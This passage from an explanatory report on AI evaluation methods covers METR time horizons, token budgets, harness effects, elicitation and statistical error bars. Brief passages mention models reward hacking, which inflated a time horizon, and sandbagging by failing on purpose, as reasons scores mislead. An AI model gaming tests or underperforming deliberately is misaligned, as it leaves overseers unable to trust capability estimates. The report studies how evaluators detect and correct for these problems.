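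The update also included tasks that require judgement, which a program can't score. METR asked models to design AI evaluations and had its own researchers grade them. The researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR had too few of these judgement tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them, but they are closer to what an AI system would have to do to run a research programme by itself.

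### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats human task times as exact, but they are very uncertain. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR estimated that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through to the time horizons and found that their confidence intervals widened by 14%.

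Random errors in the human times bias the estimates, moving them all in the same direction, which is a more serious problem than a wider interval. Some of the longest tasks on METR's list are there because the people who timed them happened to be slow or because an expert guessed too high. These tasks are easier than their recorded length implies, so a model that passes them gets too much credit. To estimate the size of this bias, METR added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons that error-free times would give.

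Leaving out failed human attempts biases the estimates in the opposite direction. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes more than six hours, at least for that person. METR left such attempts out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. The table compares these effects with others that the two analyses examined.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Source |
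|---|---|---|
| Draw a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | METR |
| Fit another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% for recent models | METR |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Down by 10–15% for recent models | METR |
| Correct for random errors in human times | Down by about 30% for the best models, but possibly anywhere from 0 to 60% | METR |
| Count failed human attempts | Up by 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |

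The doubling time is much more reliable than any single horizon. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler tried many variations, and none changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. But a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

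Errors that grow with task length would distort the measured doubling time. If METR's times were right for one-hour tasks but double the true time for 16-hour tasks, a model series that appeared to go from one hour to 16 (four doublings) would really have gone from one hour to eight (three doublings). The true doubling time would then be a third longer than the measured one. Tom Cunningham of METR raised the possibility of such errors because most of the longer tasks have no human timings. ErnestScribbler similarly suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, and has asked METR for the data to test this.

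### Equal steps on the chart

The chart has a logarithmic scale, so the step from three minutes to 30 looks the same as the step from 30 minutes to five hours. That would be right if each tenfold increase in human time made tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), doubts that equal steps on any measure of AI ability represent equal differences in ability. A degree Celsius always represents the same amount of extra heat, but nobody has a similar unit for how much better one model is than another. Lewis argues that without such a unit, a claim that AI is improving exponentially has no clear meaning.

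Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's scale on its 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. In their fullest model, the difficulty of task i for AI is:

θᵢ = f(log₂ Tᵢ) + family effect + task effect

T is the human time, and the function f converts it into difficulty. The other two terms adjust for task families and individual tasks that are harder or easier than their length suggests. In METR's formula, f is in effect a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and required only that f never decrease as T increases. They also accounted for the tendency of repeated runs of the same task to succeed or fail together.

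The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but almost flat between two and 30 minutes, where tasks that took people much longer were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Their model was also better than METR's usual approach at predicting results that were not used to fit it.

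METR's January figures put the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at 60 minutes. Three of those roughly four doublings were in the flat stretch, so the chart probably exaggerates the progress of those two years. Going from one hour to Opus 4.6's 12 hours took about another year, but the line is nearly straight in that range, so the flat stretch doesn't explain that speed. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they found that human time was a good guide to difficulty over the whole set of tasks.

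A separate problem is that the logistic curve has only two parameters, so results on very easy tasks can change the estimate for very hard ones. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although the altered results were better, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve and stretched it to the right.

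When METR tried 11 other ways of fitting Opus 4.6's results, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by about two. The version that best predicted unseen results gave all models the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this version beats METR's published method. METR's headline figures still use a separate slope for each model, so comparisons between two models' 80% horizons need particular caution.

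The exponential trend does not seem to come from the choice of a logistic curve, though some critics have suspected it does. The 50% point is roughly the middle of the range of task lengths over which a model goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing, and many other curves put it in about the same place. The trend depends on how soon new models pass longer tasks, which the choice of curve doesn't affect.

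The data are much less useful for predicting the future. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, compares four reasonable statistical models that fit the January 2026 data about equally well. The models give similar estimates for the past but very different forecasts. METR's note on limitations gives an example of how much such differences can matter. In the AI Futures model, a well-known forecast, changing only the setting for how much harder or easier each new doubling becomes moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can fully automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

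### Training towards the measure

METR keeps most of its tasks private. It has published the full text and solutions of 34 of its 228 tasks, and it asks developers not to train on them. A developer could still train for the test without the exact tasks, because the HCAST paper briefly describes each one and, as critics have pointed out, a company could pay for large amounts of similar training material. The critics counted only 14 tasks in the original set that take between one and four hours, the range where the best models improved during 2025. With so few tasks, passing one or two more would noticeably raise a model's time horizon.

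METR looked for signs of this by leaving out the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5–10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, with nearly all of the difference coming from the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found the high scores believable because Opus 4.6 was generally good at this kind of optimisation work.

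The comparison is a reasonable test for contamination by published answers but a poor test of the critics' argument, because a model trained on material that resembles METR's tasks would do well on the private ones too. This could happen even if a company wasn't trying to score well on METR's chart, since developers now train models on huge numbers of coding and mathematics problems that a computer can mark, and METR's tasks are of the same type. The METR note concedes that it is hard to write automatically graded tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance, because they would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training problems. The horizon can therefore be an accurate measure of models' ability at such tasks and still be misleading about other kinds of work.

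### Horizons and real work

METR found that time horizons differ greatly between kinds of task. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. The price of human work may not track difficulty for AI either. In its SWE-Lancer benchmark of freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success rate and the payment for a job, which ought to reflect the hours the job takes.

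AI companies have begun to publish results from their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released two days before METR's November update, covers tasks from the company's research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that take two to four hours. They did much better at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. A 50% horizon of around three hours is less than a tenth of the working week in METR's update.

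Part of that gap may arise because METR times people who have never seen the project. If OpenAI's task lengths refer to its own researchers, who know the code well, a three-hour task there could take one of METR's contractors a day or more. The rest of the gap is presumably because work that nobody has prepared as a test is harder.

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the difference discredits forecasts based on METR's chart. At 80% success, Naam finds that internal horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google, while the figures extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. This is the more serious objection, because METR's defenders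 have always trusted the trend more than the individual numbers.

The size of these ratios is uncertain for two reasons. First, Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models, so he estimated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Second, real work includes requests that nobody could fulfil as written. If 10% of the tasks are impossible, a model has to pass 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if 20% are impossible, it has to pass all of the others. Naam's comparison is good evidence that the METR horizon doesn't carry over to office work, but weaker evidence that it is off by a factor of 30 or 40.

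Epoch AI tested six models directly on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A model that falls short of that standard can still be useful if correcting its draft takes less time than writing one.

METR had already tried to measure the time saved, in a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. They worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* discusses this result alongside the rising horizons. The best models at the time had horizons of about an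 hour on METR's tasks, so METR had evidence of fast progress on its benchmark even though AI had slowed these developers down in practice.

The two results are compatible. The developers had knowledge of their own code that the models lacked, and they had to spend time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. According to the METR note on limitations, converting a time horizon into a productivity gain requires measuring these activities. The trial's result also applies only to early-2025 tools and to people working on familiar projects.

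METR then repeated the experiment with newer tools, but many developers no longer wanted to do half of their tasks without AI, and some declined to take part. Those who decline are probably the ones who gain the most from AI, so a trial without them will tend to underestimate the benefit. Suppose half of all developers save 40% of their time and the other half save nothing. The true average saving is 20%, but if most of the first group decline, the trial's average will be close to zero. METR's February 2026 follow-up was therefore weak evidence about how much AI helped by then. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions another approach, automated analysis of coding agents' records, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI.

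A newer design avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI and varying the model. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial can't show how either group would have done without AI. Its one task is also scored automatically, by the script's running time, and models already do best on that kind of work in METR's time-horizon measurements.

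## Experiments on how the test set-up changes the score

Several groups have measured how much a score depends on the test set-up by testing the same model under different conditions. The condition they have studied most is compute, the amount of processing a model may use while it works on a task. Evaluators usually measure compute in tokens, including those the model uses for its private reasoning.

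### Raising the token budget

Until late 2025, a low cap on tokens made little difference to scores. Agents lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake, so a bigger budget mostly prolonged failed attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that the newest models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allowed. Each organisation ran some of its private hacking challenges on older and newer models. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

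On about 8% of AISI's tasks, no model succeeded with 10 million tokens but at least one did with 50 million. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, or about five points per doubling. A change of that size could take a model across a capability threshold. The study had enough runs to show the effect but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

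AISI found a larger effect on its cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a multi-step attack. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Performance was still improving at 100 million, so the highest score was a lower bound on what the model could do. One of the ranges would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

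Large budgets are affordable for tasks of this kind. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model. Longer tasks can cost much more. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs, a recent model used up to a billion tokens, which would cost about $1,200 at AISI's highest price per run. To save money, AISI has released optstop, a tool that stops testing where estimates are already precise and continues where they are uncertain. AISI is also trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

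### Higher caps and the measured speed of progress

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that a cap on tokens also distorts time horizons. For each of 289 software and hacking tasks, the researchers compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person takes. When the human time doubled, the tokens needed rose by roughly 60–100%. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a strong model's time horizon depends mainly on those.

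The best models had an 80% horizon of about two hours on UK AISI's hacking tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. The second figure is rough. AISI said in May that the longest task in this set took 12 hours, so unless it has since added longer ones, the estimate depends on extending the fitted curve beyond the data.

Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low token cap holds them back more than it does older models. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, with the lower cap, that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. A 60% steeper trend would shorten that to 2.9 months, though the earlier estimate covered a longer period. Neither rate is the single correct one, because the lower budget is a better guide to what someone with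 little money can do with each new model, and the higher budget to what a government or a large criminal group can do.

AISI has kept the 2.5-million-token cap to keep results in its long-running trend comparable. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI said that without the cap, models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded close to 100% of the time on the longest tasks. The cap partly made up for a shortage of hard tasks, and a horizon measured this way reflects both a model's ability and how efficiently it uses tokens.

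### Where extra compute helps

Hacking may be unusual because an agent can tell whether an attack has worked. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in other subjects. Each model attempted every task ten times, using the same harness. In half of these runs, the harness told the model whether its answer was correct. The table shows how much the average score rose when the researchers exceeded evaluators' typical budget.

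| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
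| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. AISI's July summary reports a much larger gain for the two software benchmarks, about 25%, because it measures from a budget of 1 million tokens. Most of the improvement occurs at budgets below the upper end of what evaluators already use.

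HealthBench scores hardly changed when the models worked for longer. The models may have lacked medical knowledge that more thinking couldn't supply, but the grading model may also have failed to recognise better answers, or the harness may not have suited the task. The researchers then divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The success rate rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where success meant beating a middling score, and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath the average barely moved, and three of the newer models did worse than they had with a single long attempt. A score that doesn't improve with a longer attempt may therefore still rise when the budget is spent another way.

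These scores also rest on the assumption that someone can pick out the right answer. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers in one run and gave it credit if any of them was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated answers added 25 points if the model was told whether each one was right and 9 if it wasn't. An attacker trying to break into a computer gets that kind of feedback, but a patient asking for medical advice usually doesn't.

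### Changing the harness

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and on a long task the record of its work eventually exceeds that limit. A simple harness deletes the oldest part of the record, while compaction replaces it with a summary so that the model keeps the information it needs. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on its own cyber ranges with and without compaction, and the model did better with compaction. A test without it would have underestimated GPT-5.5's ability to carry out long attacks.

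The clearest public figures come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. A model scores well if it solves the games in few moves compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

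OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, later found a similar effect. It tested GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games, using its standard harness and another that kept the model's reasoning and used compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the maximum reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% for $26,098 in the standard harness and 98.6% for $17,332 in the other. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, far above its score at any setting in the standard one.

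Astra's best score, 99.9%, soon appeared beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored 55 percentage points higher than Sol, not 92, so about 40% of the apparent improvement came from changing the harness.

A more specialised harness can have an even larger effect. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, compared with 13% in the official harness and 38% in OpenAI's. Part of the gain may be luck, because the researchers reran games with low scores and kept the better result. The games are also public, so harness designers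 can study them before the test.

### Separating tuning from testing

Trying many set-ups and reporting only the best score exaggerates a model's ability. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 30% with every prompt. If the results are independent, the best prompt will score about 42% on average, by chance. On new tasks, the same prompt would average 30%, so evaluators keep development tasks for tuning separate from the test tasks.

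AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, gives researchers a checklist for these experiments. They first establish a baseline, so that they can tell how much their changes help. They choose the type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try prompting methods that might improve its performance. They also guard against leaks between the tasks used to tune a method and the tasks used to test it, and check how far the two sets differ, because a method tuned on short puzzles may not help with long projects. Finally, they share negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

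AISI mentions research in which elicitation improved models as much as training them with five to 20 times more compute. NAAIMES (2026), International Network guidance for outside evaluators, includes elicitation experiments in its instructions for designing and running a test.

METR's 2024 guidelines covered which failures an evaluator may correct during the final test. Evaluators could correct "spurious" failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions or a refusal that a little further training would remove. If a model misunderstood a difficult technical concept, they could try to improve it on the development tasks but could not correct a failure in the final test. Other fixes involve a trade-off. For example, an agent that checks every step may make fewer mistakes but run out of tokens. Evaluators could either correct such failures throughout or try to fix them on the development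 tasks and accept any that remained.

METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them. Distinguishing failures caused by the test set-up from failures caused by the model is still useful, because a score of zero caused by a missing file is not evidence about the model, and making the distinction requires evaluators to read the failed runs and find out why the model failed.

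### Cost per success

A low success rate can still matter if attempts are cheap. Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $20 and 5% succeed, the expected cost per success is $20 / 0.05, or $400.

At $20 per attempt and a 5% success rate, $400 pays for 20 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The average number of successes is one, but some sets of 20 attempts contain two or more and others none. A 90% chance of at least one success requires 45 attempts and costs $900. That may be a small expense for a criminal hoping to steal a large sum, but a report that gave only the 5% success rate would make the model look almost harmless.

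The calculation fails if the attempts aren't independent. A 5% average could come from a model that always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern on METR's tasks, passing every run on some and none on others. More attempts at the 19 unsolved tasks would then waste money. Evaluators need to calculate the cost for each task, or at least for groups of similar tasks.

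Cost per success also depends on the token budget. When the budget is very small, few attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. The cost falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that can no longer succeed. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on difficult challenges and suggest using the lowest point to choose a budget. That is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can understate what a model can do. Suppose raising the budget from $20 to $60 per attempt raises the success rate from 5% to 8%. The cost per success rises from $400 to $750, even though the model is more capable with the larger budget.

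Cost can also be used to compare agents with people. METR (2026) treats the score of each as a function of the money spent on the task. On most current tasks, it expects an agent's score to rise quickly and then flatten, while a person's keeps rising for longer. An agent can therefore score higher than a person when each has a budget of $50, but lower when each has $5,000, so a claim that AI outperforms experts at a task needs to include the budget.

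### Fair comparisons and best performance

An evaluator comparing two models should use the same set-up for both. But if the shared harness leaves out something one model needs, as the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness did for OpenAI's models, both the score and the ranking can be misleading.

To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, evaluators should use the best harness and largest budget that a capable attacker could plausibly have. This gives a higher and more informative lower bound on the model's capability. But it makes comparisons between models less reliable, because a team that spends three months tuning one model and a week tuning another will probably find the first more capable. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to say whether their test is meant to measure what a model can do or to compare models.

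According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet of ARC Prize accepts that companies may use different general-purpose settings, despite "a potential parity issue", if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both of its harnesses. To track progress, McFadyen and colleagues recommend running old and new models under the same rules over a wide range of budgets. Readers can then compare the models at any budget in that range and see whether the scores are still rising.

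### Claims that a model lacks an ability

A successful run shows that a model has an ability, provided the model really did the task. The reliability of a lower bound based on such runs therefore depends on how well evaluators check for reward hacking. Removing reward hacking cut METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon from about 13 hours to about six.

Failed runs are much weaker evidence than successful ones. If a model would succeed in 5% of attempts, there is a 77% chance that five attempts all fail, and a 36% chance that 20 do. The model may also have run out of tokens, lost its notes because of a poor harness, or failed on purpose (sandbagging). Developers who argue that a model is safe because it lacks an ability need to rule out these explanations.

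Evaluators can only partly show that a model lacks a capability. The case is stronger if the success rate stays near zero as the token budget rises well beyond the usual level, and if the records show the model failing at the substance of the task rather than at using its tools. A second team should also try with its own harness, since the first may have missed an easy improvement. Even then, the result supports only a limited claim, such as that the model failed 45 attempts at each task with this harness and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The claim also gets weaker with time, because tokens become cheaper and people build better harnesses for models already in use.

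## Statistical studies of what a score means

Even when the harness and the token budget stay the same, a score depends partly on chance, because the benchmark could have included different questions and the model could have answered the same questions differently. Other sciences have measured this kind of uncertainty for decades, but AI developers mostly ignored their methods. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) described the usual practice as printing the highest score in bold, often without testing whether chance could explain the lead.

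### Two kinds of accuracy

A score of 70% on a 200-question benchmark can mean how well the model does on those 200 questions or how well it would do on all questions of the same kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3. They treat the two as separate quantities, each with its own error bar.

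For generalized accuracy, the simplest method is to imagine that the authors picked the 200 questions at random from a huge pool. If the questions are independent, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6 points either side, or 64–76%.

Benchmark accuracy can be much more precise. If a model always gets the same 140 questions right and the other 60 wrong, every run will score exactly 70%. Its benchmark accuracy has no chance error, although it might score higher or lower on a new set of 200 questions. If a model instead has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, its score will change from run to run, but averaging ten runs narrows the margin of error from 6 points to 2 for both kinds of accuracy.

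Most models fall somewhere between the two. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Repeats therefore can't shrink the margin by more than about 42%, and an evaluator who wants to shrink it further needs more questions.

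### Questions that come in groups

The simple formula fails if the questions aren't independent. A reading test may ask five questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. If scores within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is larger by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3

The 200 questions then give only as much information as 67 independent ones. The margin grows by a factor of the square root of 3, from 6 points to about 11.

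Miller checked how much this mattered on real tests of Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its correct standard error was three times the simple one, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test. Because the effect varies this much, evaluators have to calculate it for each benchmark.

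Comparing two models question by question gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Suppose they score 70% and 78% on the same 200 independent questions. If an evaluator treats the scores as unrelated, the margin of error on the 8-point difference is about 9 points, so the lead could be luck. But models tend to get the same questions wrong. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the question-by-question comparison reduces the margin to about 6 points, and chance is no longer a likely explanation. *evalci* (2026), a software library, implements this comparison and the correction for groups, because evaluators had the formulas but no standard software.

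### Mixed models in NIST AI 800-3

Keller and colleagues go further with generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In its simplest form, such a regression predicts the chance p that an AI model answers a question correctly from the model's ability a and the question's difficulty d:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

METR's time-horizon curve has a similar form, but METR uses human working time to represent difficulty. The regression here estimates difficulty from the AI models' own results. It also assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve and estimates its width.

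Generalized accuracy is the average chance of success over that curve. For example, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (0). If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, its generalized accuracy is only about 65%, because hard questions lower its chances more than easy ones raise them.

The study tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, compares three ways of calculating intervals on GPQA-Diamond. The three methods gave similar accuracies but different intervals.

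| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average and standard error | Too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Average over repeated runs of each question | Valid and much narrower | Valid and narrower |
| Mixed model | Not shown | Narrowest, if its assumptions hold |

Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without a significant difference in generalized accuracy. The benchmark difference is enough to rank them on a leaderboard, but not to claim that one is better at science.

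The difficulty estimates showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the models. Unexpectedly, the question writers' own difficulty labels, such as "hard undergraduate", predicted poorly which questions the models would fail. Either people and AI models find different questions hard, or the labels were wrong to begin with.

The regression also splits the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other on whether arguments are logically valid. The models got the same question right in one run and wrong in the next more often on the logic task than on the table task.

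*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, points out that a company can work around a model's failures if they always occur on the same tasks, but not if they occur on different tasks each time. The researchers tested 14 models, running each task five times, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025.

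### HiBayES and small samples

AISI's HiBayES applies similar regressions to data with several layers, such as repeated attempts at questions grouped by subject. It is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values (the prior) and updates that range with the test results. It reports a credible interval, which contains the true value with a stated probability if the statistical assumptions are right.

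Its main advantage is partial pooling, in which the estimate for one group of tasks also uses results from related groups. Suppose a model passes four of five attempts at one group of hacking tasks but averages 40% on many similar groups. Five attempts are weak evidence for a rate of 80%. If the groups are similar enough for the average to count as much as five attempts, the estimate becomes (4 + 0.4 × 5) / 10, or 60%. This makes estimates from small samples less erratic, but if the model really is unusually good at that kind of hacking, pooling will understate its ability until the evaluator collects more data.

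*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) analysed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. It estimated accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44–49%) and 84% for reasoning (83–85%). A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most test reasoning. *HiBayES* put overall performance about midway between the two subjects, which makes more sense if both matter equally.

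The paper also argues that conventional error bars are too narrow, but its comparison on these data is unfair because it sets error bars of one standard error against a 95% interval from HiBayES. A conventional 95% interval for the coding score would be about 44–50%, almost the same as the HiBayES interval. Pooling makes little difference here because each subject has more than a thousand questions.

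The more useful result comes from GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants. On most tasks, the models either passed every attempt or failed every one. A regression that gave each task its own success rate fitted the results better than one that didn't. In that regression, extra reasoning helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty. It also helped o1 on easy and medium tasks, but not clearly on hard ones.

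Luettgau and colleagues want developers to account for this uncertainty in their capability thresholds. If the threshold is 25% and a model passes 28 of 100 independent tasks, the chance that its true rate is above 25% is roughly three in four, assuming all rates were equally plausible beforehand. A developer could decide before the test how high that chance must be to require more safeguards.

Their rule for declaring two models equal is less convincing. It treats them as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. But a model that has attempted only ten questions has a very wide interval, so the rule would count it as equivalent to many models that are better or worse.

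### Stopping once the estimate is precise

Evaluators usually run every question the same number of times, even if the first few runs have already settled the answer. AISI's optstop recalculates a credible interval as results come in and ends the runs once the interval is narrow enough, for example five percentage points wide. If the questions vary too much to reach that target in a reasonable number of runs, it stops when the interval is barely shrinking. It applies these rules to single questions and to groups of questions. The questions need to be in random order, and Inspect doesn't shuffle them by default.

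AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends first trying the tool in "shadow mode", in which the evaluation runs to the end and the tool records where it would have stopped. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested it this way in nine settings with about 2,000 planned runs each. Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. The savings were largest for scores on a continuous scale, because each one carries more information than a pass or a fail.

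These results show that stopping early gives nearly the same score as a full run, but the intervals can be too narrow. When Pilditch simulated pass/fail tests with a known true success rate, intervals that should have contained that rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

Stopping early could also miss a dangerous ability. In the settings with continuous scores, optstop would have stopped after 54 to 142 runs, before the model had tried all 200 questions once. That may be enough to estimate an average, but one of the untried questions could be the only dangerous task the model can do. The tool has a safeguard for rare successes, which treats the interval as five times wider when the estimated success rate is below 1%. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately.

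### When an AI model does the grading

The calculations so far assume that the scorer marks every answer correctly. For written answers, the scorer is often another AI model. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* describes evidence that such scorers prefer longer answers, certain writing styles and answers from their own family of models. Adding questions doesn't reduce these biases, because they affect every answer.

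AISI's framework has people and the AI grader mark the same answers, and then fits a regression:

score = average + effect of the model + effect of the grader

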